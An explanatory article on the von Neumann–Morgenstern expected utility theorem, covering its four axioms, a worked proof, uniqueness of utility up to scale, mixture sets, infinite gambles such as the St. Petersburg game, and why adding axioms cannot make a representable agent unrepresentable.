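# Can adding axioms to decision theory only narrow the class of representable agents? The logic of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

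## What does the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem say, and which gambles does it cover?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, published in the 1940s by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, is a result in decision theory about choices whose outcomes depend on chance. According to the theorem, an agent's preferences meet four conditions if and only if each possible outcome can be assigned a number, called a utility, such that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. An agent who prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk and milk to coffee, for example, fails one of the conditions.

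Much of economics and decision analysis rests on this equivalence. People who work with it have often wanted to add a condition that seems as reasonable as the existing four, drop one that seems too strong, or apply all four to options with infinitely many possible results. The effect of such a change on the formula depends on details that short summaries of the theorem tend to omit, especially which risky options the agent ranks.

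### Outcomes, gambles and mixtures

Let X be the set of outcomes. An outcome is a final result that the agent may receive, such as fifty dollars or a week in Rome, with no further chance involved. A gamble, often called a "lottery" or "prospect" in the literature, is a probability distribution over outcomes, and p(x) is the probability of outcome x under gamble p. A finite gamble gives positive probability to only finitely many outcomes, and those probabilities add up to 1. Receiving $50 for certain is a finite gamble with p($50) = 1. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* starts from finite gambles, which it calls simple probability measures.

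"Finite" here describes the gamble, not the set X. X may contain every whole number of dollars, and a ticket that pays either $3 or $1,000,000 is still a finite gamble because it has only two possible outcomes.

Two gambles p and q can be combined into a mixture, ap + (1 − a)q, which is a gamble that yields p with probability a and q with probability 1 − a. Suppose p pays $100 or nothing on the toss of a fair coin and q pays $50 for certain. Their half-and-half mixture gives a 25% chance of $100, a 25% chance of nothing and a 50% chance of $50. A mixture of two finite gambles is always another finite gamble. The Alignment Forum entry on the theorem builds its whole collection of gambles this way, counting every outcome as a gamble and every probability distribution over a finite set of gambles as another gamble. Repeating that step never produces a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes,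 such as a coin tossed until it first lands heads, with a different prize for each possible number of tosses.

Treating a mixture as a single distribution assumes that the agent cares only about the outcomes and can work out the overall probability of each when the prize in one gamble is another gamble, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* points out. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes this a separate axiom, called reduction, so it has five axioms where most authors have four. The difference is only in presentation, but it shows that counting axioms can mislead unless we also check what each author has built into the definition of a gamble.

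An agent's preferences are a relation ≽ on gambles, where p ≽ q means the agent finds p at least as good as q. If p ≽ q but not q ≽ p, the agent strictly prefers p, written p ≻ q. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written p ∼ q. The relation's domain is the set of gambles it ranks, which in the theorem is the set of all finite gambles over X.

### The four axioms

A preference axiom is a condition that such a relation may or may not satisfy. It is not an axiom of mathematics, which a proof takes for granted; it sorts agents into those who satisfy it and those who do not. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, adds that some preference axioms serve as criteria of consistency or coherence, while others are structural or simplifying assumptions. The four in the theorem apply to all finite gambles p, q and r:

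1. Completeness: p ≽ q or q ≽ p (or both).
2. Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
3. Continuity: if p ≻ q and q ≻ r, then there are probabilities a and b, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that ap + (1 − a)r ≻ q and q ≻ bp + (1 − b)r.
4. Independence: for every probability a greater than 0, p ≽ q if and only if ap + (1 − a)r ≽ aq + (1 − a)r.

Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, so it can't find them incomparable. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. It also applies to indifference, which Denti (2015) illustrates with money in *Expected Utility*. If an agent is indifferent between any two sums that differ by no more than some small amount, perhaps a cent, then applying transitivity one cent at a time implies that the agent is indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars.

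Continuity applies to any three gambles that the agent ranks strictly from best to worst. Suppose the agent prefers $100 to $50 and $50 to nothing. Then some gamble between $100 and nothing, with a chance of $100 close enough to 1, must be better than a certain $50, and another, with a chance close enough to 0, must be worse. An agent could violate this axiom without contradiction by ranking $50 between the other two sums but preferring it to every gamble between them, however small the risk of ending up with nothing.

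The restriction to strict preferences matters. Suppose that p ∼ q and q ≻ r. Any mixture of p and r that gives r positive probability is worse than p, and therefore worse than q. A continuity axiom that required some such mixture to be strictly better than q would exclude ordinary agents who rank gambles by their average utility.

Independence gives the utility formula its form. Suppose a coin, possibly biased, determines what an agent receives. On tails the agent gets r, and on heads the agent gets either p or q, whichever they chose beforehand. Independence requires the agent to choose between p and q as they would without the coin, whatever r is. Someone who prefers $50 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing must therefore also prefer a 10% chance of $50 to a 5% chance of $100, because the second pair of options is the first pair with a 90% chance of nothing mixed into each.

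### The theorem

Let X be any set of outcomes and ≽ a preference relation on the finite gambles over X. Then ≽ satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a real number u(x) to every outcome x, such that for all finite gambles p and q

p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

Each sum is the gamble's expected utility. It runs over the outcomes that have positive probability under the gamble, so it has finitely many terms and always yields a definite number. If a function u ranks the gambles in this way, it is an expected utility representation of the agent's preferences, and the agent is representable on the finite gambles. The domain must be specified because an agent may be representable on one domain but not on a larger one.

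The "if and only if" means that the representable agents are exactly those who satisfy the four axioms. It is surprising that every agent who satisfies the axioms is representable, and proving it takes work. The converse, that every representable agent satisfies the axioms, follows almost at once from the arithmetic of averages.

The theorem also fixes u except for its scale and zero point. If u represents an agent's preferences, then another function v represents the same preferences exactly when v = αu + β for some positive number α and some number β.

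### A worked example

An agent who satisfies the axioms and prefers more money to less faces three possible outcomes, $0, $50 and $100. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so we can set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. The agent's preferences then determine u($50). To find it, we offer the agent a choice between $50 for certain and a gamble that pays $100 with probability a and nothing otherwise, and adjust a until the agent is indifferent. Suppose this happens at a = 0.7. The gamble has expected utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and indifference means equal expected utility, so u($50) = 0.7.

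That one answer determines how the agent ranks every gamble over the three sums. Suppose p gives a 60% chance of $50, q gives a 40% chance of $100, and each otherwise gives nothing. The expected utility of p is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and that of q is 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, so the agent prefers p, even though p pays $30 on average and q pays $40. This is consistent because the agent maximises the average of u, and u is not proportional to money. The agent is indifferent between two gambles over these sums whenever 0.7 × (probability of $50) + (probability of $100) is the same for both. On a graph with the two probabilities as its axes, the sets of equally good gambles are parallel straight lines.

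The same method assigns utilities to outcomes outside the original range. If the agent is indifferent between $100 for certain and an even chance of $200 or nothing, then half of u($200) equals 1, so u($200) = 2. Now suppose the agent is indifferent between staying at $0 and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of winning $100 and a one-third chance of losing $80. The utility of losing $80 must then be −2, because two thirds of 1 and one third of −2 add up to 0.

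Rescaling the utilities does not change the agent's choices. With v = 10u + 5, the three sums get the values 5, 12 and 15, and the two gambles get 9.2 and 9.0, so p still ranks higher. Squaring the utilities reverses the ranking of these gambles. The squares 0, 0.49 and 1 keep the three sums in the same order, but p now gets 0.294 and q gets 0.40. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares utility with temperature. 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, where the figures are 68 and 50, yet the ratio of any two temperature differences is the same on both scales. Likewise, every utility function that represents this agent puts the utility of $50 seven tenths of the way from that of $0 to that of $100.

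This surprised many economists. Since the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and others had argued that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences, such as tea above coffee and coffee above milk. On that view, any numbers in the right order represent the preferences equally well, so an average of them would be meaningless. Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order, and von Neumann arrived at a simpler version of the idea.

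### How the theorem got its present form

Von Neumann and Morgenstern discussed their utility theory mainly in qualitative terms in their 1944 book on game theory, and added the proof as an appendix to the second edition in 1947. Modern versions of the theorem use four axioms, including independence. According to Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, no edition of the book, including the third in 1953, explicitly mentions independence, and its absence caused great confusion.

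The proof was nevertheless correct, because independence had come in through a definition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied mixing to whole classes of gambles between which the agent is indifferent, rather than to single gambles. This operation makes sense only if replacing p with an equally good p′ never changes how good the mixture is, which is a form of independence. They drew a parallel with mass, where joining an object to either of two equally heavy objects gives the same total. Physicists have confirmed this for masses by experiment, but as Fishburn and Wakker remark, experiments on preferences have repeatedly contradicted the corresponding assumption. Norman Dalkey saw the hidden assumption in 1949, but few people noticed, and Edmond Malinvaud's 1952 explanation resolved the confusion. By then Jacob Marschak and John Nash had each published independence as an explicit condition,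 in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*.

Israel Herstein and John Milnor generalized the theorem in 1953. They replaced the set of gambles with any set whose members can be mixed, and proved that preferences on it satisfy their axioms exactly when some affine function ranks its members as the agent does. A function is affine if its value at a mixture is the average of its values at the parts, weighted as in the mixture. Qin and Shubik (2015) follow the older usage and call an affine function that ranks the alternatives correctly a "measurable utility". The proof on MIT OpenCourseWare covers only a finite X, where there is always a best and a worst outcome. Herstein and Milnor's result needs neither, so it also covers finite gambles over an infinite X.

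Their version of independence looks far weaker than the usual one because it covers only indifference and only half-and-half mixtures: if p ∼ q, then ½p + ½r ∼ ½q + ½r. Denti shows that, together with completeness, transitivity and a slightly different wording of continuity, it admits exactly the same agents as the full axiom. Two lists of axioms can therefore describe the same class of agents even if one looks weaker.

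### What a representation does and does not mean

A representation describes an agent's ranking of gambles but not how the agent arrived at it, so the agent is usually said to act "as if" maximising the expected value of u. A person may satisfy all four axioms without ever calculating an expected value.

The theorem also doesn't establish that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms. *On The Independence Axiom* recounts a familiar argument that rational agents must maximise expected utility because von Neumann and Morgenstern proved it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets this argument out in steps. One premise is that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, another is the theorem itself, and a third is that the function u supplied by the theorem is the agent's true utility function. Only the second is mathematics, so someone who thinks it rational to violate independence can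 accept the proof and reject the conclusion.

The third premise raises the question of what u measures. The value u($50) = 0.7 came from a choice between a sure sum and a gamble. It doesn't follow that $50 brings the agent 70% of the happiness that $100 would. HET Website's *The Early Debates* calls it common and misleading to infer that the formula measures preference in some deeper sense. MIT OpenCourseWare calls the utility "cardinal", but only in the sense that a non-linear change of scale would alter the preferences it represents. When Fishburn and Wakker wrote, there was still debate about whether u also measures how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another.

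The theorem's domain is limited in two ways. First, it covers only gambles with known probabilities, such as bets at a roulette table, and most decisions in life do not come with probabilities attached. Second, it covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. The four axioms, as stated above, place no condition on gambles with infinitely many, so an agent could satisfy all four, have a u for the finite gambles, and rank the infinite ones in any way at all. Fishburn therefore treats general probability distributions in a separate chapter, with separate axioms.

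## How do the four axioms produce a utility function?

The theorem's proof uses the same method as the worked example, where we found that $50 had a utility of 0.7 from an agent's choices between $50 and various chances of $100. For any agent who satisfies the axioms, this method assigns exactly one number to each outcome, and ranking finite gambles by the average of these numbers gives the agent's own ranking.

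Suppose first that X has a best outcome b and a worst outcome w, so that b ≽ x ≽ w for every outcome x. If X is finite, completeness and transitivity guarantee that it has both. An infinite X may also have both, as with all sums of money from $0 to $100. Let G(a) be the mixture ab + (1 − a)w, which yields b with probability a and w otherwise. We want to find, for every finite gamble, a mixture G(a) that the agent considers equally good. We can then compare two gambles by comparing the probabilities of b in their matching mixtures.

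If an agent is indifferent between b and w, then by transitivity it is indifferent between all outcomes, and independence extends this indifference to all finite gambles. Any constant function u represents such an agent. The rest of the argument covers the case b ≻ w.

We can illustrate the proof with the agent from the worked example. This time there are four possible sums, $0, $20, $50 and $100, so b is $100 and w is $0. Let g be the gamble that pays $100 with probability 0.2, $50 with probability 0.5 and $20 with probability 0.3. We want to determine how good g is.

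The proof also needs independence for strict preference and for indifference, but the axiom is stated only for ≽. Both versions follow because the axiom is an "if and only if" statement. Mixing r into p and q in the same proportion therefore changes neither whether p ≽ q nor whether q ≽ p, which together determine whether the agent strictly prefers one or is indifferent.

### More weight on the best outcome is better

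The agent prefers G(a) to G(c) whenever a is greater than c. This needs an axiom because an agent who enjoys suspense might prefer a 90% chance of $100 to $100 for certain, which independence rules out.

G(0.7) and G(0.4) both pay $100 with probability 0.4 and nothing with probability 0.3. They differ only in the remaining 0.3, where the first pays $100 and the second pays nothing. Each is therefore a mixture with weight 0.7 on the same gamble r, which pays $100 with probability 4/7 and nothing otherwise. The other 0.3 of the weight is on $100 in G(0.7) and on $0 in G(0.4). Since the agent prefers $100 to $0, independence implies that they prefer G(0.7) to G(0.4).

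In general,

G(a) = (a − c)b + (1 − a + c)r and G(c) = (a − c)w + (1 − a + c)r,

where r yields b with probability c/(1 − a + c) and w otherwise. Because b ≻ w, one application of independence gives G(a) ≻ G(c). In the extreme case, with a = 1 and c = 0, the two gambles share nothing and the claim is just b ≻ w. It follows that G(a) ≽ G(c) exactly when a ≥ c, and that the agent is indifferent between two such mixtures only if they are the same mixture.

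### One probability for each outcome

Now take an outcome x that the agent ranks strictly between b and w. We would expect G(a) to be worse than x when a is close to 0 and better when a is close to 1. The proof has to show that G(a) and x are equally good at exactly one value of a.

Let s be the least upper bound of the probabilities a for which x ≻ G(a), that is, the smallest number that none of those probabilities exceeds. Completeness implies that x ≻ G(s), G(s) ≻ x, or x ∼ G(s). Continuity rules out the first two cases, so x ∼ G(s).

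Suppose x ≻ G(s). Then b ≻ x ≻ G(s), so by continuity some mixture of b and G(s), with positive weight on b, is still worse than x. This is also a mixture of b and w, with a weight on b greater than s. That contradicts the fact that s is an upper bound on the weights for which such a mixture is worse than x.

Suppose instead that G(s) ≻ x. Since x ≻ w, continuity implies that some mixture of G(s) and w, with positive weight on w, is still better than x. This mixture is G(t) for some t smaller than s. By the previous step and transitivity, G(a) is also better than x for every a above t. So no probability above t belongs to the set that defined s, which makes t an upper bound of that set. This is impossible, because t is smaller than s and s is the least upper bound.

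Only x ∼ G(s) remains. If x were also as good as G(t), transitivity would give G(s) ∼ G(t), and the previous step would give s = t. So exactly one probability s satisfies x ∼ G(s), and we call it u(x). An outcome as good as b gets u(x) = 1, and one as good as w gets u(x) = 0.

For the agent in the example, u($100) = 1, u($0) = 0, and u($50) = 0.7 as before. Suppose the agent is also indifferent between $20 for certain and a 40% chance of $100, so that u($20) = 0.4. The axioms guarantee that such numbers exist, and the agent's tastes determine their values.

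Continuity is necessary here. The agent mentioned earlier, who prefers $50 to every gamble that risks ending with nothing, has no u($50). For that agent s is 1, since $50 is better than G(a) for every a below 1. But G(1) is $100 for certain, which is better than $50, so there is no a at which the agent is indifferent between G(a) and $50.

Denti reaches the same result faster by starting from Herstein and Milnor's version of continuity. It requires the set of probabilities a for which G(a) ≽ x and the set for which x ≽ G(a) to be closed, meaning that each contains all its limit points. By completeness, every probability from 0 to 1 is in at least one of these sets. The first contains 1 and the second contains 0, so neither is empty. An interval cannot be divided into two non-empty closed sets with no member in common, so the two sets must share a member, which is u(x).

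### Replacing the outcomes of a gamble

The agent is indifferent between $50 and G(0.7). The gamble g is a half-and-half mixture of $50 and another gamble, which pays $100 with probability 0.4 and $20 with probability 0.6. By independence, the agent is therefore indifferent between g and the gamble we get by replacing $50 with G(0.7). This replacement turns the 0.5 probability of $50 into an extra 0.35 probability of $100 and 0.15 of $0. We can then do the same for $20, turning its 0.3 probability into 0.12 of $100 and 0.18 of $0.

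| Gamble | $100 | $50 | $20 | $0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| After replacing $50 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| After replacing $20 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The last row is G(0.67). Since each replacement left the agent indifferent, transitivity gives g ∼ G(0.67). The expected utility of g is also 0.67, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.67. Since $50 ∼ G(0.7), this agent prefers $50 for certain to g, even though g pays $51 on average.

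The same procedure works for any finite gamble p. We replace each of its outcomes x by G(u(x)), one after another. Outcome x has probability p(x), and its replacement yields b with probability u(x), so it contributes p(x)u(x) to the final probability of b. The total is U(p) = Σ p(x)u(x), so the agent is indifferent between p and G(U(p)).

So on this scale, the expected utility of a gamble is a probability of getting the best outcome, b. The formula multiplies and adds because that is how we calculate the overall probability of b in a two-stage gamble.

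By transitivity, p ≽ q if and only if G(U(p)) ≽ G(U(q)). Since more weight on b is better, this holds if and only if U(p) ≥ U(q). This completes the proof for any X with a best and a worst outcome.

### Why the gamble must be finite

The argument replaces one outcome at a time, so it ends only if the gamble has finitely many outcomes. In the earlier gamble, where a coin is tossed until it first lands heads, the first prize has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. After ten replacements, there is still a 1/1,024 chance of receiving one of the original prizes. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between the original gamble and the one reached after any finite number of replacements, but every such gamble still includes some of the original prizes as well as b and w. None of the four axioms implies that the agent is also indifferent between the original gamble and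 the mixture of b and w that these gambles approach.

We could ignore the remainder, whose probability shrinks towards zero, if we could assume that it is no better than the best outcome, b, and no worse than the worst, w. The original gamble would then lie between two mixtures of b and w whose weights on b differ by only 1/1,024 after ten replacements, and by less with each further replacement, so only one value would be possible for it.

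The weak point is the word "surely", because the remainder is itself a gamble with infinitely many prizes. Independence implies that a finite gamble is no better than its best prize, since we can replace its prizes with the best one, one at a time, without ever making the gamble worse. But this argument needs one step per outcome, so it does not cover infinite gambles. The four axioms allow an agent to prefer an infinite gamble to b even if every prize in it is at most as good as b. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that an agent's preferences over finite gambles, together with the axioms, therefore do not determine their preferences over infinite ones.

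### When there is no best or worst outcome

Suppose now that X contains every whole number of dollars, positive and negative, and that the agent always prefers more money. Then there is no best outcome b or worst outcome w. The proof still works if we apply it to one finite range of outcomes at a time and then join the resulting utility scales.

We choose two reference outcomes that the agent doesn't consider equally good, say $0 and $100, and give them utilities 0 and 1. To compare two finite gambles, we list all their outcomes together with the two reference outcomes. The list is finite, so it has a best and a worst outcome, and the proof above applies to gambles over it, giving a scale on which the worst outcome has the value 0 and the best has the value 1. We can then subtract a constant from this scale and multiply by a positive number so that $0 gets 0 and $100 gets 1.

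In the worked example, the agent's choices implied a utility of 2 for winning $200 and −2 for losing $80. If we run the proof with these as the best and worst outcomes, losing $80 gets the value 0, $0 gets 0.5, $50 gets 0.675, $100 gets 0.75 and $200 gets 1. Subtracting 0.5 and multiplying by 4 turns these into −2, 0, 0.7, 1 and 2. The utility of $50 is 0.7, as it was when the scale ran only from $0 to $100.

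This agreement holds because the adjusted utility of an outcome depends only on how the agent compares it with the two reference sums. If x is better than $100, the agent is indifferent between $100 for certain and a gamble that yields x with some probability a and $0 otherwise. Then a·u(x) = 1, so u(x) = 1/a, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also gives for this case. If x is worse than $0, the agent is indifferent between $0 for certain and a gamble that yields $100 with some probability a and x otherwise. Then a + (1 − a)u(x) = 0, so u(x) = −a/(1 − a). Neither formula depends on the ends of the stretch, so x gets the same utility on every stretch that contains it, and we can use these values to define u on all of X. Since any two finite gambles fit on some stretch, u ranks them correctly.

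With a best and a worst outcome, the utilities all lay between 0 and 1. Without them, the utilities may have no limit. An agent who ranks gambles by the average amount of money they pay considers $100 for certain as good as a one-in-ten-thousand chance of $1,000,000, so u($1,000,000) = 10,000. For larger sums, the matching probability is smaller and the utility higher. Continuity requires the probability to be greater than zero for each sum, but it doesn't require a positive lower limit that holds for all sums.

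But utility can be bounded even when there is no best outcome. The four axioms also allow an agent who can only receive $0 or more and has u($x) = 2 − 2/2^(x/100). This agent always prefers more money to less, but $200 has a utility of 1.5, $300 has 1.75, and no sum reaches 2.

### Every expected utility ranking satisfies the axioms

The converse is much easier. Suppose an agent ranks finite gambles by U(p) = Σ p(x)u(x) for some function u. In the mixture ap + (1 − a)q, outcome x has probability ap(x) + (1 − a)q(x). If we multiply by u(x) and add up over all outcomes, we get

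U(ap + (1 − a)q) = aU(p) + (1 − a)U(q).

So U is affine. All four axioms follow from this equation and the ordinary properties of numbers.

Completeness holds because, of any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other. Transitivity holds because "at least as great as" is transitive for numbers. Independence holds because, by the equation, mixing r into both p and q multiplies the difference in their expected utilities, U(p) − U(q), by a. Since a is positive, the difference keeps its sign, or stays zero if it was zero.

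For continuity, suppose U(p) > U(q) > U(r). A mixture of p and r has the same expected utility as q when its weight on p is exactly

(U(q) − U(r)) / (U(p) − U(r)),

which lies strictly between 0 and 1. Any greater weight below 1 makes the mixture better than q, and any smaller weight above 0 makes it worse. With $100, $50 and $0 as the three options, the example agent's critical weight is 0.7, so an 80% chance of $100 is better than $50 and a 60% chance is worse.

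Each of the four axioms is therefore necessary, meaning that every agent representable on the finite gambles satisfies it. The longer half of the proof showed that the four together are also sufficient.

### Why the utility function is unique up to scale

Suppose that u and v both represent the same agent's preferences, and that u comes from the proof, with u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0. The agent is indifferent between x and a gamble that yields b with probability u(x) and w otherwise. Since v also ranks gambles by expected value, it must give both the same value:

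v(x) = u(x)v(b) + (1 − u(x))v(w) = v(w) + (v(b) − v(w))u(x).

This has the form αu(x) + β, with β = v(w) and α = v(b) − v(w), which is positive because the agent prefers b to w. Once we know v for two outcomes that are not equally good, we know it for all of them. If X has no best or worst outcome, the two reference outcomes replace b and w, and the equations for outcomes above or below them give the same form. If the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, u and v are both constant, so they differ by a constant.

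Conversely, every function αu + β with positive α represents the same preferences as u. The probabilities in a gamble p add up to 1, so the expected value of αu + β is αU(p) + β, which ranks gambles in the same order as U(p).

The uniqueness applies only to utilities whose expected value ranks the gambles. Other ways of scoring gambles can also put them in the right order. In the earlier example, squaring the utilities of the outcomes reversed the ranking, but squaring the two expected utilities, 0.42 and 0.40, preserves it. With these squared scores, however, the score of a mixture is no longer the weighted average of the scores of its parts.

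### The abstract version

Much of the proof never mentions outcomes. Herstein and Milnor's theorem isolates that part. Their setting is a mixture set: a set M, together with an operation that takes any two members p and q and any probability a and yields a member ap + (1 − a)q. The operation must obey three rules:

1. 1p + 0q = p.
2. ap + (1 − a)q = (1 − a)q + ap.
3. a(cp + (1 − c)q) + (1 − a)q = acp + (1 − ac)q.

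The third rule makes a two-stage mixture equal to the corresponding one-stage mixture, much like the reduction axiom that some authors list separately. Finite gambles obey all three rules by simple arithmetic. The points of a triangle also obey them if we take ap + (1 − a)q to be a point on the line between p and q, so the members of M need not be gambles.

Suppose that an agent's preferences on M satisfy the VNM axioms and that M has a best member b and a worst member w. The first two steps of the proof apply without change, except that they now give a number to every member p of M and not just to outcomes. Call this number V(p), so that p ∼ G(V(p)). To show that V is affine, take a mixture ap + (1 − a)q and use independence twice, to replace p by G(V(p)) and then q by G(V(q)). The result is a mixture of b and w whose weight on b is aV(p) + (1 − a)V(q). Hence

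V(ap + (1 − a)q) = aV(p) + (1 − a)V(q).

If M has no best or worst member, we can again join scales, each calibrated on a preference interval, which Denti defines as all the members ranked between two given ones. Independence ensures that a mixture of two members of an interval stays inside it, so the interval's scale covers the mixture too. Like u, V is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as Qin and Shubik note.

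Herstein and Milnor obtained V from their half-and-half version of independence. Applying this version repeatedly covers mixtures with weights such as 1/4, 3/4 or 5/8, but extending it to the remaining weights and to strict preference requires continuity and considerably more work, so Denti proves the theorem from the full independence axiom. Herstein and Milnor's continuity axiom refers only to sets of probabilities between 0 and 1, so it makes sense on any mixture set. The versions that economists often use require a notion of when two gambles are close to each other.

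The proof that V is affine takes two replacements, however complicated p and q are, so it holds even if M contains infinite gambles. To get from V to expected utility, we set u(x) equal to the value of V at the gamble that yields x for certain, then divide a gamble into its parts. In the example, g is a half-and-half mixture of $50 and a gamble that pays $100 with probability 0.4 and $20 with probability 0.6. The second gamble has the value 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, so V(g) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.67, as before. Every finite gamble can be divided in finitely many steps into outcomes received for certain, so its value is Σ p(x)u(x). An infinite gamble cannot be, and its value under an affine V need not be an expected utility.

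*Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) proves both directions of the theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks every inference in a formal proof. In the source file, *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, Parsert assumes a finite, non-empty set of outcomes and derives the expected utility formula from an affine function by induction, starting with outcomes received for certain and adding one mixture at a time.

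## Can an added axiom make a representable agent unrepresentable?

Adding an axiom cannot make a representable agent unrepresentable, because it does not change the agent's preferences. If a function u ranks the finite gambles as the agent does, it still does so after someone proposes a fifth axiom, whether or not the agent satisfies that axiom.

For finite gambles, the VNM theorem guarantees an expected utility representation for every agent who satisfies its four axioms. That includes every agent who also satisfies a fifth axiom, whatever the fifth is. If the domain includes infinite gambles, the four axioms don't guarantee a representation. Depending on the fifth axiom, the agents who satisfy all five may then all have one or all lack one.

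### A longer list of axioms never describes more agents

On any given domain of gambles, a list of axioms determines a class of preference relations, which contains every relation that satisfies the whole list. Let [A] be the class for a list A, and let B be a longer list that includes everything in A. Then:

1. Any relation that satisfies all of B also satisfies all of A, so every member of [B] is a member of [A].
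2. If every member of [A] is representable on the domain, so is every member of [B].

This proof doesn't depend on what the axioms require, so it also covers axioms nobody has thought of. [B] is the same class as [A] if the new axioms are redundant, and smaller otherwise.

When we add axioms, the class shrinks, but we can still prove everything we could before and may be able to prove more. Whatever is true of every member of [A] is true of every member of [B], so anything that follows from A also follows from B. The VNM axioms imply that the agent is representable on the finite gambles, so that conclusion still holds whatever axioms we add to them.

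Suppose we add an axiom requiring caution about money, so that for any two different sums, the agent prefers the sum halfway between them to an even chance of either. The agent from the worked example gave $0, $50 and $100 the utilities 0, 0.7 and 1. They prefer $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, because 0.7 is more than 0.5, so they satisfy the new axiom on these three sums. An agent who ranks gambles by their average payout is indifferent between the two options and violates the axiom. The enlarged set of axioms excludes this second agent, but they are still representable, with u($x) = x.

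The theorem gives each agent their own utility function, so an agent whose function conflicts with a fifth axiom isn't in the class of agents who satisfy all five. Someone might expect the added axiom to make a representable agent unrepresentable if they think of u as a single function for everybody, which has to meet a fifth requirement on top of the first four.

The theorem has no exceptions, so learning more about an agent who satisfies its axioms cannot show that the agent is unrepresentable. Everyday reasoning can also mislead us here, because extra information can overturn a conclusion that was only likely. If we hear that an animal is a bird, we conclude that it can fly, but we withdraw that conclusion if we then hear that it is a penguin.

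A new axiom may persuade someone to change their preferences. If their new preferences satisfy all five axioms, the person is still representable on the finite gambles. If no preferences satisfy all five, the person can adopt the new axiom only by giving up an old one, and may then lose their utility function.

### An example with thirteen agents

The argument works only if the original axioms guarantee a representation. An example with few enough cases to count shows what happens without that guarantee.

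Suppose an agent ranks only three options: a week in Rome, a week in Paris, and a fair coin toss that decides between the two. Completeness and transitivity allow thirteen rankings. Six have no ties, six have exactly one tie, and one has all three options tied.

An expected utility representation must give the toss a utility exactly halfway between those of Rome and Paris. Only three of the thirteen rankings fit:

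- Rome, then the toss, then Paris
- Paris, then the toss, then Rome
- all three equally good

So completeness and transitivity alone leave three representable agents and ten unrepresentable ones.

Adding independence removes all ten unrepresentable agents. Rome is a half-and-half mixture of Rome and Rome, and the toss is a half-and-half mixture of Paris and Rome, so independence requires the agent to rank Rome against the toss as they rank Rome against Paris. It also requires them to rank the toss against Paris as they rank Rome against Paris. Only the three representable rankings meet both requirements.

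Suppose that instead of independence we add an axiom called love of suspense, which requires the agent to prefer the toss to either trip. Three rankings satisfy this axiom, since the agent may prefer Rome to Paris, prefer Paris to Rome, or be indifferent between them. None of the three is representable, because the expected utility of the toss is halfway between the utilities of the two trips and so cannot be greater than both.

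Adding the love-of-suspense axiom did not make any agent unrepresentable. It removed seven of the original ten agents and kept the other three. Adding both axioms removes all ten.

### A disagreement about infinite wagers

This distinction matters in an online discussion of whether utility functions must be bounded. One participant suggested adding two axioms to the VNM axioms. The first would specify when one infinite wager is strictly better than another, and the second which infinite wagers a rational agent should treat as equally good. The participant thought an agent who satisfied both, along with the VNM axioms where they apply, would probably not be "fully" representable by a utility function.

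The post's author replied that this made no sense, because adding axioms lets us conclude more, not less. So the VNM theorem still gives such an agent a utility function valid for finite gambles, and the new axioms can only add restrictions. The participant accepted the correction.

The reply is right about finite gambles, for the reason just given. But the participant may have conceded too much, because a full representation would also have to cover infinite gambles, and the VNM axioms don't guarantee one that does. Whether agents who satisfy the new axioms have such a representation depends on which axioms we add. The post's author thought the proposal sounded like an existing axiom, such as the seventh in Leonard Savage's theory of decisions, which does extend expected utility to infinite gambles. Other axioms have the result the participant expected.

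*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes an agent of this kind, Lin. Lin values every extra dollar equally and ranks finite gambles by their average payout, so u($x) = x represents her preferences among them. She also has preferences over infinite gambles, where she respects dominance, meaning that she prefers one gamble to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better.

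Lin considers buying a ticket for the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The ticket pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 if it happens on the third, and so on. Compare it with a shortened game that stops after n tosses and pays nothing if none of them lands heads. The shortened game is a finite gamble, and its average payout is

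½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + … + (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = n dollars.

The full game never pays less than the shortened one and sometimes pays more. So for every n, Lin values the ticket at more than n dollars, which means no sum of money can match it.

A prize better than any sum of money, such as a priceless painting, is worth more than the ticket, because the ticket always pays a finite sum. If Lin owns the painting, keeping it is sure to turn out better than exchanging it for the ticket. Every possible price is therefore too low or too high. Russell and Isaacs conclude that no utility fits the ticket, not even an infinite number or a more exotic quantity. If one did, we could imagine a prize worth exactly that much and repeat the argument. This assumes that Lin's preferences would still respect dominance after we added the imaginary prize to the outcomes.

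Both sides of the exchange could have cited Lin, since she is representable on the finite gambles but has no full representation. Dominance does not cause this failure. Any expected utility representation of her preferences on the larger domain would also have to represent them on the finite gambles, so it could only be u($x) = x, apart from scale and zero point. The ticket's expected utility would then be 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is not a real number.

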